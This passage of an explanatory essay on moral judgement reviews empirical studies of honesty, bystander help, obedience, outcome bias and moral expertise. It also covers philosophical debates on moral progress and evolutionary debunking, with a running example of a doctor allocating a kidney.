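Field studies give a better impression of people. For *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. Research assistants took the wallets to hotels, banks, police stations and similar places, told an employee they had found the wallet in the street, and left. Each wallet was a transparent card case with a shopping list, a key and business cards giving the owner's email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45.

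Employees emailed the owners of about 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also put $94.15 in some wallets. The reporting rate in those countries rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one. Security cameras and the presence of other people did not explain the pattern. The wallets that the researchers collected still contained more than 98% of the money.

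The researchers also surveyed people in those three countries, who said that not returning a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held. The wallet results fit the idea that people are more likely to do the right thing when they see the alternative as clearly wrong, even if the alternative pays better. The 299 people whom Cohn and colleagues asked to predict the American results expected fewer returns when there was more money. Their average guess fell from 73% for an empty wallet to 55% for one with $94.15.

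There are reasons to be careful with these results. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, suggests that employees may have followed the example of the assistant, who had apparently just chosen not to keep the wallet himself. Returning lost property may also have been part of their job. Many wallets never led to an email, which could mean theft, laziness or a belief that the owner would come and ask.

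The last possibility matters most in China, which had one of the lowest rates. FORRT's replication database entry, *Civic honesty around the globe*, lists one repetition of the study, by Yang and colleagues (2023), with a mixed outcome. Yang's team handed in wallets at 500 places in ten Chinese cities. According to NetEase's *中国人诚信度排名垫底?* ("Do the Chinese rank last for honesty?"), 27.4% of the owners received an email, but the team recovered 77.8% of the wallets. Hung and colleagues, in *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms* (2025), found that Chinese participants were much more likely to put a WeChat contact on their belongings than an email address. An employee who keeps a wallet safe behind the desk may be doing exactly what she thinks she should, but she would have counted as a failure in the original study.

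Bystanders often intervene in public fights, even though it takes courage. In *Would I be Helped?* (2019), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied 219 security-camera recordings of arguments and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, England. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim in 90.9% of them, and the rate did not differ detectably between the three cities. The usual view of bystanders is more pessimistic, largely because of the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, which newspapers said 38 people had watched without helping. Historians and psychologists have since questioned that story.

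On average, about 16 bystanders were present and just under four of them stepped in, so most did nothing that the researchers counted as help. They may still have met their own standards, since a fifth person may only get in the way of four who are already pulling two men apart. The recordings also had no sound, so a bystander who only shouted at the men to stop would not count as helping. But the figures could also overstate how often people help, because a single calming gesture was enough to count and all the cameras were in busy central areas.

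Philpot and colleagues found that the chance that somebody helped rose with the size of the crowd. This does not refute the older laboratory finding that each person is less likely to help when others are present, because the overall chance of help can rise even if each member of the crowd becomes less willing. Whether anybody helps is what matters most to the victim. But to judge whether people live up to their own standards, we would need to know what each bystander thought she ought to do, and a camera cannot record that.

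### Dilemmas on paper and dilemmas with mice

Most of the experiments on consistency and framing used written cases. In 2018, Dries Bostyn, Sybren Sevenhant and Arne Roets tested whether people's answers to such cases match what they do. They brought participants into a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other one mouse. A machine was about to give the five mice a painful but harmless shock, and the participant had 20 seconds to press a button that would send it to the single mouse instead. The shock was not real, but participants did not know that.

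Eighty-four percent of those who faced the mice pressed the button, but only 66% of a separate group who read about the same situation said they would. Participants had also answered conventional written dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Their answers did not predict who would press the button, but they did predict some of what people felt and thought about the decision, such as how uncomfortable it made them.

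The failure to predict the choice is less striking than it sounds, because five people in six pressed the button, which left little variation to predict, and because a shock to a mouse is very different from a death on a railway line. The 18-point gap between the two groups is harder to dismiss, since both faced the same choice about the same mice. People may be bad at guessing what they will do, or seeing five animals about to suffer may give the numbers more weight than reading about them does. In either case, the participants in front of the cages did not necessarily decide worse than those who only read about the choice.

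Researchers who use only written cases can learn about people's judgements, but they need further evidence to draw conclusions about people's decisions. Doctors allocating a real kidney, for example, might favour different patients from the ones volunteers chose on a screen.

### How ethics professors behave

If people behave badly because they haven't thought enough about ethics, ethics professors should behave better than most. In a study published in 2014, Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, eating meat, donating blood and organs, and keeping in touch with one's mother. For some of these, they also measured conduct directly. For example, they sent the professors emails that looked like messages from students, and about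 60% of each group replied.

The ethicists had stricter views on some of the eight questions but did not behave clearly better on any of them. Sixty per cent of the ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 19% of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the non-philosophers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

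The 37% of ethicists who ate meat could all have come from the 40% who did not think it was bad, so these percentages alone do not prove that any ethicist was a hypocrite. To find people who break their own standards, researchers have to compare each person's views with that person's conduct. Schwitzgebel and Rust did this and found that ethicists' conduct matched their views more closely than other professors' did on voting, but less closely on charity.

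Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. They also found that ethicists behaved no better than other professors on most questions, but this time ethicists who disapproved more of eating meat also reported eating less of it. Both surveys relied heavily on what professors said about themselves. The surveys also cannot show how the ethicists would have behaved if they had not studied ethics, since people who find it hard to be good may be drawn to the field.

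Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as good as those around them, rather than good by an absolute standard. On this explanation, a professor who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong may conclude that everyone is morally a little worse than she had thought, and keep eating meat as her colleagues do.

### Bad judgement, weak will or a bad situation

Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement weakness of will. A participant who rolls a 2 and reports a 5 may be weak-willed, knowing that she shouldn't lie but wanting the money. She may also think that a lie about a die is harmless, in which case she has not broken her own standard. Or she may persuade herself, only while the money is on offer, that the lie is harmless. Then the temptation has distorted her judgement as well as her conduct. Researchers in the die-roll experiments can't tell these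 cases apart, because they see only the reported 5.

The same doubt applies to Milgram's volunteers. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that many of them continued because they believed in the value of the research. If so, they misjudged what science could justify and were not especially weak-willed. Burger's repetition gives this view some support, because participants refused to go on when the experimenter resorted to telling them that they had no other choice.

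A gap between judgement and conduct also doesn't show which one is wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery, but cannot bring himself to do it. Huck has done wrong by his own standard, but nearly every reader today would say the standard was wrong. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the story in 1974 to show that a person's sympathies can be better than his principles.

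The situation has a large effect on how people act, whatever their judgements are. In variations of Milgram's experiment, obedience fell to 40% when the man was in the same room and to about 20% when the experimenter gave his orders by telephone. The effect of money on honesty also depends on the situation. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis with 10,923 participants, found that people working together lied more when the financial incentives were high. Higher stakes had little effect on people rolling dice alone, however, and made people more likely to return a wallet.

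Character still matters, since 35% of Milgram's volunteers defied an experimenter in the same room. Abeler and colleagues also cite several studies in which people who cheated in the laboratory task were more likely to cheat outside it. Predicting what someone will do requires knowing about both the person and the pressure they are under.

Some situational effects also prove error in the same way framing effects do. Whether the experimenter gives his orders in person or by telephone should make no moral difference to the man receiving the shocks. Obedience differed by about 45 percentage points between those two versions, so by the *d*/2 rule an average of at least 22% of decisions across the two were wrong, whether or not obeying was right. This is more than twice the minimum error from the average wording or order effect that Demaree-Cotton collected. The director's call puts the doctor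 under similar pressure, and the hospital could forbid such calls without first finding out whether she has poor judgement or a weak will.

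## What history and the origins of moral belief suggest about error

If the doctor makes the same mistake every time, asking her again or rewording the case won't reveal it, and neither will comparing her with colleagues who share it. Whole societies seem to have made such mistakes. Aristotle thought that capturing slaves could be just, and under the law in the Book of Exodus, a master went unpunished for beating a slave who got up after a day or two. A Greek slave owner could have given the same answer about slavery every week of his life and never acted against his conscience. To find out how common shared mistakes are, philosophers have looked at what past societies accepted and at what causes people's moral beliefs.

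### The induction from past societies

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) argues that Western societies are probably committing a grave wrong today without knowing it. By a moral catastrophe he means wrongdoing that is serious (closer to death or slavery than to an insult), large in scale (he has in mind something like a million victims a year), and the responsibility of many members of society.

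Williams's first argument is inductive. Almost every earlier society, he writes, discriminated systematically, started unnecessary wars and accepted torture as routine, and he suspects that many of those involved sincerely thought they were doing right. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, yet they crucified people and kept slaves. Williams's parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. If present values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious, though hundreds of earlier generations were equally sure of their own. He thinks the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, and that his parents' generation did not.

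The moral failures of past societies are good evidence that some serious errors remain, but poor evidence of how many. Past societies copied from each other, so a hundred slave-owning societies are not a hundred independent failures. A society in which critics can publish and victims can vote may also find its mistakes sooner than Rome did, although the Romans could have pointed to improvements of their own.

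Some historical errors were also about facts. A person might have supported genocide because he believed in a Jewish conspiracy to overthrow civilisation. Williams counts this as the same catastrophe as one that starts from a false moral belief, and it is the same for the victims. But such a case is clearer evidence of bad ethical decisions than of bad ethical judgement, since he might have judged correctly if he had known the truth.

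### Counting the ways to go wrong

The second argument, which does not rely on history, is that a society may be confident in each of its moral beliefs and still have little reason to be confident that all of them are true. It has to answer many questions on which a mistake would be a catastrophe, such as whether fetuses or farm animals have moral standing, how severely to punish criminals, and how much rich countries owe to poor ones. Williams calculates that if we have 95% confidence in each of 15 independent propositions, the chance that all of them are true is about 46%.

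With ten questions and a 90% chance of being right on each, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one mistake is about 65%. This holds only if the questions are independent, meaning that being wrong about one doesn't change the chance of being wrong about another. The table keeps the 90% chance for each question and changes only how the mistakes are related.

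| How the mistakes are related | All ten right | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Each mistake rules out all the others | 0% | 100% |
| Independent | 35% | 65% |
| Partly shared cause | 65% | 35% |
| All ten answers right or wrong together | 90% | 10% |

Suppose instead that errors partly share a cause. There is an 80% chance that the society's general outlook is sound, in which case each answer has a 98% chance of being right. If the outlook is unsound, each answer has a 58% chance. Overall, each answer still has a 90% chance of being right.

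Mistakes on real moral questions are probably correlated, some negatively and some positively. As Williams points out, a society cannot punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently, and mistakes that exclude each other make it more likely that there is at least one. But a society that wrongly thinks only humans matter may go wrong on farming, hunting and medical experiments together, and shared causes like this raise the chance of making no mistakes above 35%.

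Shared causes of error do not reduce the average number of mistakes. Ten questions with a 10% chance of error each produce one mistake on average, whether or not the mistakes are related. A shared cause makes it less likely that a society makes any mistakes, but those it makes tend to come in groups. If its ten answers are either all right or all wrong, it has a 90% chance of making no mistakes and a 10% chance of making ten.

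The result depends as much on the starting figures as on independence. With a 99% chance of being right on each question, a society would get all ten right about 90% of the time. Nobody has measured these chances. Williams thinks his figures are conservative, but someone who trusts present moral views more will use higher ones and worry less.

He doubts that societies can protect themselves by playing safe on each question, because they can often go wrong in either direction. A country may be fighting too many foreign wars or failing to rescue people from tyrants. He recommends faster intellectual progress and institutions that are easy to change, such as laws that lapse unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them.

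### Judging the past by present standards

The induction relies on today's standards to count past views as mistaken. Unless there is an independent check on those standards, a critic can say that values have simply changed, and that a Roman would have found modern values just as mistaken.

This objection does not undermine all of the evidence. Romans thought slavery was permissible, and almost everyone now thinks it is not. If the question has one right answer for both societies, one of them is wrong. The same reasoning showed that a person who gave two different answers a week apart had made an error, and it does not assume that the later answer is better. The objection does not defeat Williams's conclusion either. If present standards are right, most past societies went badly wrong, which is the premise his induction needs. If present standards are wrong about something as large as slavery,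 present societies are already making a serious mistake. A relativist would deny that the two societies were answering the same question, but Williams says he is writing mainly for moral realists.

Some past practices also failed by standards people accepted at the time. Courts tortured suspected witches because of false beliefs about what they had done. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, emphasises the principle of treating like cases alike unless someone can name a relevant difference. Campaigners for racial and sexual equality relied heavily on this principle, and it can be used against a slave owner who demands liberty for himself. But people can also become consistent by excluding more people, and Hopster acknowledges that some societies have moved in that direction.

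These replies can show that past societies made errors, but showing that the changes since then have been corrections also requires a theory of moral progress.

### What moral progress is evidence of

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that the direction of moral change is evidence that people have been correcting their moral errors. Values have become more liberal, in the broad sense of recognising the moral equality of persons, respecting individual dignity and opposing gratuitous violence and coercion. He thinks the best explanation is that liberal values are correct and people have gradually discovered this. He cites the fall in Europe's murder rate from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today, and notes that slavery, which many societies once accepted, is now illegal in every country. Attitudes to war,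 torture, women's suffrage and racial segregation have moved the same way across most of the world.

In Huemer's account, people differ in how biased they are, and in each generation a few see slightly more of the moral truth than the rest. No one has to see all of it. John Locke, for example, argued that the state should tolerate other religions but refused to extend this to atheists. Once toleration between believers was normal, later reformers could extend it to atheists. Huemer thinks such reformers tend to win because they argue better and hold more influential positions. He claims that people now know some ways they should not act, not that most moral beliefs amount to knowledge.

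Huemer accepts that a culture's moral beliefs cannot be defended by relying on those same beliefs. He compares moral beliefs with his belief that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old, which he holds because experts in his society say so. In most societies in history, trusting the experts would have given him a false answer. He still knows the Earth's age, because his society reached its answer by a reliable method. In the same way, someone brought up to think slavery wrong can know that it is wrong if her culture reached this view reliably. But it is difficult to show that it did. Scientists can test their methods against predictions, whereas the main evidence that moral reform is reliable is that it produced values which people now accept.

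Huemer therefore needs the pattern of convergence to support his case. Hopster replies that the trends he lists are not independent. Opposition to slavery and opposition to racism influenced each other, as did the end of empires and the spread of democracy. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights together after the Second World War, so its wide acceptance doesn't show that many countries reached the same conclusion separately. Growing wealth and trade also affected many countries at once. Related trends are weaker evidence than the same number of separate ones, just as multiplying probabilities is less reliable when the questions are related.

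Hopster draws on Pleasants (2010), who found that people had recognised the moral case against slavery well before the abolitionists succeeded. Abolition also required a competitive alternative to slavery, which the market economy provided through wage labour. Hopster concludes that history is easier to explain if there are no mind-independent moral truths. That goes further than the evidence, because the arrival of wage labour can explain why abolition succeeded when it did without settling whether the abolitionists were right. But he does show that convergence is much weaker evidence of accuracy than Huemer suggests.

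Buchanan and Powell (2018), in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, explain the same changes without assuming a steady tendency to improve. They focus on inclusiveness, the widening of the group of beings that people think deserve moral concern. Many people now think that animals matter for their own sake, and that society owes support to severely disabled people who can neither contribute to it economically nor threaten it. According to Buchanan and Powell, the usual evolutionary explanations can't account for this, because early human groups that gave animals moral standing would have lost food, hides and labour. The philosopher Philip Kitcher suggests that wider concern is now advantageous, since oppressed people can retaliate. Buchanan and Powell answer that the harms of global inequality fall mostly on those already worst off, and that farm animals cannot retaliate.

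Buchanan and Powell's own explanation is that human morality responds to conditions. Allan Gibbard, reviewing their book, compares this to a switch that harsh conditions set to "be exclusive" and mild conditions set to "be inclusive". The setting depends on how harsh people believe their conditions are, so a demagogue can make them less inclusive by persuading them that they are under threat. In favourable conditions people can also examine and change their norms, an ability Buchanan and Powell call open-ended normativity. Gibbard finds the account plausible but notes that people could use this ability to make their norms worse, and that nobody has fully explained why some moral arguments convince people and others do not.

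Huemer thinks moral progress shows that people's moral errors tend to shrink over the centuries, while Buchanan and Powell think it shows that people can correct errors in good times and may return to them in bad times. On either account correction is slow, and the recognition that slavery was wrong came too late to help slaves in Rome.

### The evolutionary debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by tracing it to causes that have nothing to do with whether it is true. The best-known version for ethics comes from Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. It applies to all judgements about what is good or what people have reason to do, and runs roughly as follows:

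1. Natural selection has had a very large influence on which evaluative judgements people make.
2. If evaluative truths are independent of people's attitudes, as realists think, then selection either pushed people towards those truths or had no relation to them.
3. If there was no relation, most evaluative judgements are probably wrong, unless people were extraordinarily lucky.
4. If selection did push people towards the truths, it did so because grasping them helped our ancestors to reproduce.
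5. That is a poor scientific explanation, because a better one is available.
6. So realism leads either to widespread error or to a poor scientific explanation.

As evidence that natural selection influenced moral beliefs, Street points out that people across cultures tend to think they should care for their children, return favours and punish those who harm them. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left fewer descendants. She thinks selection shaped basic tendencies that humans partly share with other animals. These tendencies, along with culture and reflection, then influenced full judgements. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often have felt called upon to kill another man's children.

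She compares selection that has no relation to the truth with setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Reflection may not correct the resulting errors, because people can examine one value judgement only by relying on others, which selection also influenced.

She thinks a better explanation is that certain judgements spread because of what they made people do. Parents who thought they should care for their children did care for them, and so left more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true. This is simpler than supposing that they perceived a moral fact. It also explains tendencies that many people reject on reflection, such as favouring members of one's own group. Artiga (2015) disagrees, arguing in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts all fail.

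Street finds it implausible that people are mostly wrong about ethics, so she rejects realism and holds that evaluative truths depend on people's attitudes. Her argument therefore gives reason to doubt human accuracy only if realism is true.

Richard Joyce, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), draws a more sceptical conclusion about moral judgements. He imagines that you believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, then discover that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe this. The belief is true, but you should stop trusting it until you find other evidence. Joyce argues that if natural selection gave people moral beliefs because those beliefs were useful, and their truth plays no part in the explanation, they are similarly unjustified. They could still be true, and his argument gives no estimate of how often they are wrong.

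### Replies to the debunkers

Some philosophers reply that selection did not favour people for grasping moral truths, but that the match between belief and truth would still not be luck. In a 2010 paper, David Enoch argued that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured beliefs that helped people survive, including the belief that survival is good. People's beliefs would then roughly match the truth because both are connected to a third factor, survival.

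Critics object that this assumes the kind of value judgement that is under suspicion. Enoch can reply, as Irikefe did about eyesight, that nobody can defend a human ability without relying on it at some point. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, avoids assuming that the value judgement is true. He argues that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a certain claim about value is true and the other side if it is false, so the dilemma adds nothing to the worries they already had. Replies like Enoch's show how people could be reliable if some of their basic values are correct. They help little with details, since the goodness of survival supports both Ruth and Daniel.

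Others reply that the argument undermines too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a Harvard seminar, sets out the common objection that if evolution refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. It seems much harder to accept that what the evidence supports depends on our attitudes than that reasons for action do. Huemer similarly argues that people know mathematical truths even though numbers do not cause anything, so moral facts could also be knowable without causing anything.

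Joyce has an answer in the case of mathematics. If three lions are chasing someone and two give up, it matters that one is left. We have to assume that simple arithmetic is true to explain why it helped our ancestors, but we can explain why caring for children helped them without assuming that they ought to have done it. This weakens the comparison with mathematics but leaves the worry about reasons for belief in place, because a debunker has to rely on such reasons to argue at all.

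Joshua May defends moral reasoning against empirical sceptics more generally in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018). He argues that to debunk a large share of moral beliefs, a sceptic has to find an influence that is both substantial and defective, and that most candidates are only one or the other. The order in which people read two cases is a defective influence, but its effects are often modest. Whether someone caused harm deliberately or by accident substantially affects people's judgements, but this influence isn't defective because the difference is morally relevant. The weak results from studies of how bad smells and clean hands affect moral judgement fit May's view well.

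History is a problem for May, however. Growing up in a slave-owning society was a substantial influence on what people thought about slavery, and a defective one. May can reply that this discredits particular beliefs and not moral reasoning as a whole, which reformers used to argue against slavery. That is fair, but people in such a society would have needed to know which of their beliefs to distrust.

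### From societies to a single decision

The historical record makes it likely that people in any society, including today's, share some serious moral errors. It is much weaker evidence of how likely a particular judgement is to be wrong. In the example with ten independent questions, the chance of at least one mistake was 65%, even though each answer had a 90% chance of being right.

Most of the best-known historical errors were also about who counts. Slave owners, conquerors and segregationists gave some people little or no moral weight. The doctor gives Ruth and Daniel full moral weight, but she is unsure how to weigh five years of dialysis against extra years of life. A mistake like those of the past would more likely involve someone who never reached the waiting list, for example because the hospital does not consider people with severe learning disabilities for transplants. She could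 miss that mistake even if she weighed Ruth's and Daniel's claims perfectly.

Evolutionary explanations help with a particular decision when they cast doubt on one influence on it and not the others. People's tendency to favour relatives and members of their own group has an obvious evolutionary explanation and a long record of harm, so the doctor should be suspicious if she prefers Ruth because Ruth reminds her of her aunt. If she prefers Ruth because of Ruth's years on dialysis, the general debunking argument gives her no reason to switch to Daniel, since it casts the same doubt on the value she places on his extra years of life.

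## Whether results or track records can identify good moral judges

People often judge a decision by how it turned out. The doctor who chose Ruth for a kidney transplant looks wise if Ruth is off dialysis a year later and foolish if Ruth's body rejects the kidney within a week, although the doctor made the same choice for the same reasons in either case. A hospital deciding which doctors to trust with the next kidney needs to know how much it can learn from results and what else it could use.

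### A good decision that ends badly

Suppose a 55-year-old man has a heart condition and so much chest pain that he has stopped working. Without surgery, he can expect to live to 65, in pain. If he survives a bypass operation, it will relieve the pain and he can expect to live to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Surgery gives him an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 without it, so his doctor recommends it. He dies on the operating table. The recommendation was still the better one given what the doctor knew, even though the man would be alive if the doctor had advised against surgery.

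In the calculation, a year of life has the same value whenever it comes. A man who wants above all to see his daughter married next month could reasonably refuse the operation. A doctor can use expected value to handle uncertainty once someone has decided how good each result is.

Where people agree on what counts as a good result, a long record can show who decides well. Suppose one doctor picks operations that 92% of patients survive, and another picks operations that only 80% of similar patients survive. After one patient each, there is a 75% chance that both doctors have the same result and a 6% chance that the worse doctor has the better result. After 50 patients each, the better doctor will have fewer deaths about 95% of the time. The hospital has no equivalent result to count when choosing between Ruth and Daniel, because one patient gets the kidney and the other does not, whoever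 makes the choice.

### Outcome bias

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) used the bypass case to test whether people can judge a decision without being swayed by its result. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The students knew the outcome as well as everything relevant that the decision-maker had known. They rated the doctor's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

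Judging by results is often sensible, because a bad result may mean that the decision-maker ignored a warning. Baron and Hershey ruled out this possibility by stating the probabilities. In a later experiment they used bets on a fair roulette wheel, where there could be no hidden information. One man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They even gave lower ratings to people who had taken the safe option if the gamble would have paid off.

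The researchers asked eight of the students in the first experiment whether outcomes should affect such ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The doctor's decision was rated 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when the patient died, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. The doctor's decision was identical in both versions, so the *d*/2 rule applies to its ratings too. Whatever rating the decision deserved, people missed it by an average of at least 0.68 points, half the difference between the two ratings.

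Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most of these participants thought that outcomes should count. Only 44 said that outcomes should not count, and even they rated successes higher. The others may have been following their own standard, but it is a poor one for choosing a doctor, because good luck with one patient does not carry over to the next. The replication used a single medical case, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Aiyer and colleagues cite research from 2019 suggesting that the bias is weaker in more senior people.

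### Moral luck

Results also affect how much people blame each other. Suppose two men drive home drunk, equally carelessly. One gets home safely, and the other hits and kills a child who runs in front of his car. Most people blame the second driver far more. Yet many of them also think people are to blame only for what they can control, and both drivers controlled the same things. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck, a term from Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. To be consistent, a person has to say either that the drivers are equally to blame or that blame can depend on luck.

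Baron and Hershey point out that it can make sense to punish by results even if the unlucky driver is not a worse person. Courts rarely know exactly how careless someone was, and the amount of damage is a clue. A simple rule based on results may also set a clearer precedent. They therefore asked participants about the quality of the thinking behind each decision, because participants asked about responsibility might have answered about punishment.

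A hospital looking for good judges does not have to solve the problem of moral luck. Even if the driver who killed a child deserves more blame than the other driver, he showed no worse judgement when he decided to drive.

### When experience makes intuition trustworthy

The doctor might say that after twenty years she can just tell which patient should have a kidney. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, worked out when such a claim deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied the skills of fire commanders and nurses. They expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions. First, the environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, which are signs that in fact go with what the person is judging. Second, the person must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues, which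 takes practice and prompt, clear feedback.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found a set of signs, some not yet in the medical literature. Stock traders fail the first condition, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

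Confidence does not make a judgment reliable when these conditions are missing. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he could foresee how each would do. The training school's results showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he still felt just as sure about the next candidate.

In some environments, people learn the wrong lesson from experience. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls these environments "wicked", and those with quick and accurate feedback "kind". Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who was proud of predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself, because he examined their tongues with his fingers and did not wash his hands between patients.

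Hospital ethics consultants are a good test of whether ethical work meets the two conditions. They advise patients, relatives and staff on questions such as who may refuse treatment on behalf of an unconscious patient. Watson and Guidry-Grimes argue in *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics* that consultants can become experts at this, even though their environment is wicked. Both are consultants, so they have an interest in the answer, but they are frank about the difficulties.

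Watson and Guidry-Grimes report that the ethicists in their department hold quite different philosophical views but agree on what to recommend in the vast majority of cases. A newcomer could therefore learn to recognise the features of a case that these ethicists respond to. But the ethicists also work under the same laws and hospital policies and spend time together, so the newcomer might learn to predict their recommendations without getting better at judging what is right.

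The second condition is harder to meet. A surgeon can usually tell whether she has fixed the problem, but ethics services rely on less direct evidence. Some ask the people who requested a consultation what they thought of it, and some record how long patients stay in hospital. Watson and Guidry-Grimes warn that both measures can mislead. For example, the director who wanted Daniel to have the kidney would be pleased with a consultant who agreed with him, even if the advice was poor. The two writers want regular feedback from well-placed people on the full range of a consultant's skills, but they admit that nobody yet knows which feedback indicates skill.

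Some mistakes also destroy the evidence against them. Suppose a consultant thinks that an unconscious man would not want to live with a severe disability, and advises the doctors to stop treatment. If she is wrong, he will have died and cannot tell her. Like the physician with the unwashed hands, she could make this mistake for decades and think that her experience supported her judgment.

Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have expertise in some parts of their work and not in others. That is probably true of ethics consultants. They can find out fairly quickly whether a patient has understood her options or a family has calmed down, so they can get better at explaining options and calming families. But they never find out whether waiting time should outweigh years of life.

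### Only a doctor can recognise a doctor

If the hospital cannot identify good judges by their results, it might try to recognise their expertise directly. Plato raises a problem with this in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks how someone could tell a real doctor from an impostor. He would have to question them about health and disease, the subjects doctors know about. But he could not tell whether their answers were true without knowing medicine himself, so it seems that only a doctor can recognise a doctor.

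Patients can assess doctors without knowing medicine because they can see who recovers. McGrath argues that ethics has no such independent check. An outsider can assess a supposed moral expert only by thinking through the moral questions herself, and someone who can do that reliably has little need of the expert. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce, in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, trace the difficulty to disagreement about ends. Two doctors may disagree about whether the purpose of allocating kidneys is to be fair to those who have waited or to save as many years of life as possible, so they would measure success differently.

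Cholbi gave the credentials problem its name in a 2007 paper. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person facing a complex moral question either is a moral expert or is not.
2. If she is, she does not need another expert's advice.
3. If she is not, she lacks the knowledge to tell whether the advice she gets is correct.
4. So people who need a moral expert cannot recognise one.

Cholbi concludes that the problem cannot be solved, whether or not moral experts exist. He also argues that a real moral expert must be motivated by her own advice. Outsiders could then observe whether people act on the advice they give, but this does not help much. A fanatic may live by terrible advice, and ethics professors, who should be good candidates for moral expertise, do not behave clearly better than their colleagues.

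The third step is too strong, because people can often recognise an answer they could not have found. Kahneman and Klein mention the puzzle of finding a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find "sky" quickly, but everyone can see that it works. Similarly, a consultant might tell the doctor that Ruth missed two years on the waiting list because a clerk lost her referral. The doctor had not thought to ask, but she can see at once that it matters. An adviser who regularly notices such things earns some trust. But if he then says that seven years of waiting outweigh ten extra years of life, the doctor cannot see at once whether he is right, so she faces Cholbi's problem again.

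Watson and Guidry-Grimes reply that in medicine, too, exams are a weak guide to who will be a good doctor, and track records are hard to come by. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses ethics consultants on these grounds alone. But medicine can check many of its methods by counting recoveries, even when a patient cannot tell whether her own doctor is good.

### Goldman's criteria

The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested in 2001 that laypeople can choose between rival experts without understanding the subject. *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility* (Harris, 2024) describes Goldman's criteria and their weaknesses, though not for ethics in particular. In 2012 the philosopher Martin Hoffmann applied similar criteria to morality and concluded that none is suitable. The table shows the main difficulty with each criterion in a case like the doctor's.

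| What an outsider can look at | Difficulty in ethics |
|---|---|
| Who argues better and answers objections | A skilled advocate could argue for Ruth or for Daniel |
| How many other experts agree | The outsider must first know who the other experts are |
| Degrees, posts and reputation | Those who award them face the same problem |
| Interests and biases | Two people with nothing to gain may still disagree |
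| Track record | Nobody can score it without answering the moral questions |

Some of these criteria are weak in any field. Harris gives the example of a scientist debating someone who thinks the Earth is flat. The scientist has a limited number of arguments, and her opponent can prepare for all of them, but he can surprise her with as many bad arguments as he likes. Harris also doubts a later suggestion that people should trust experts who seem open-minded and humble, since impostors can fake both.

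Philosophers' opinions of themselves illustrate the problem with using reputation to identify good moral judges. Bina and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of more than 4,000 philosophers from almost 100 countries. Nearly 50% thought that philosophers have both better analytical skills in moral matters and better knowledge of what is right on particular occasions, while almost 40% thought they have only the better skills. This confidence doesn't show that philosophers are better moral judges, since astrologers might be just as confident in astrology. Asking the public wouldn't settle the question either, because a lay reader's rating of a philosopher's answer is only as reliable as the reader's own judgement.

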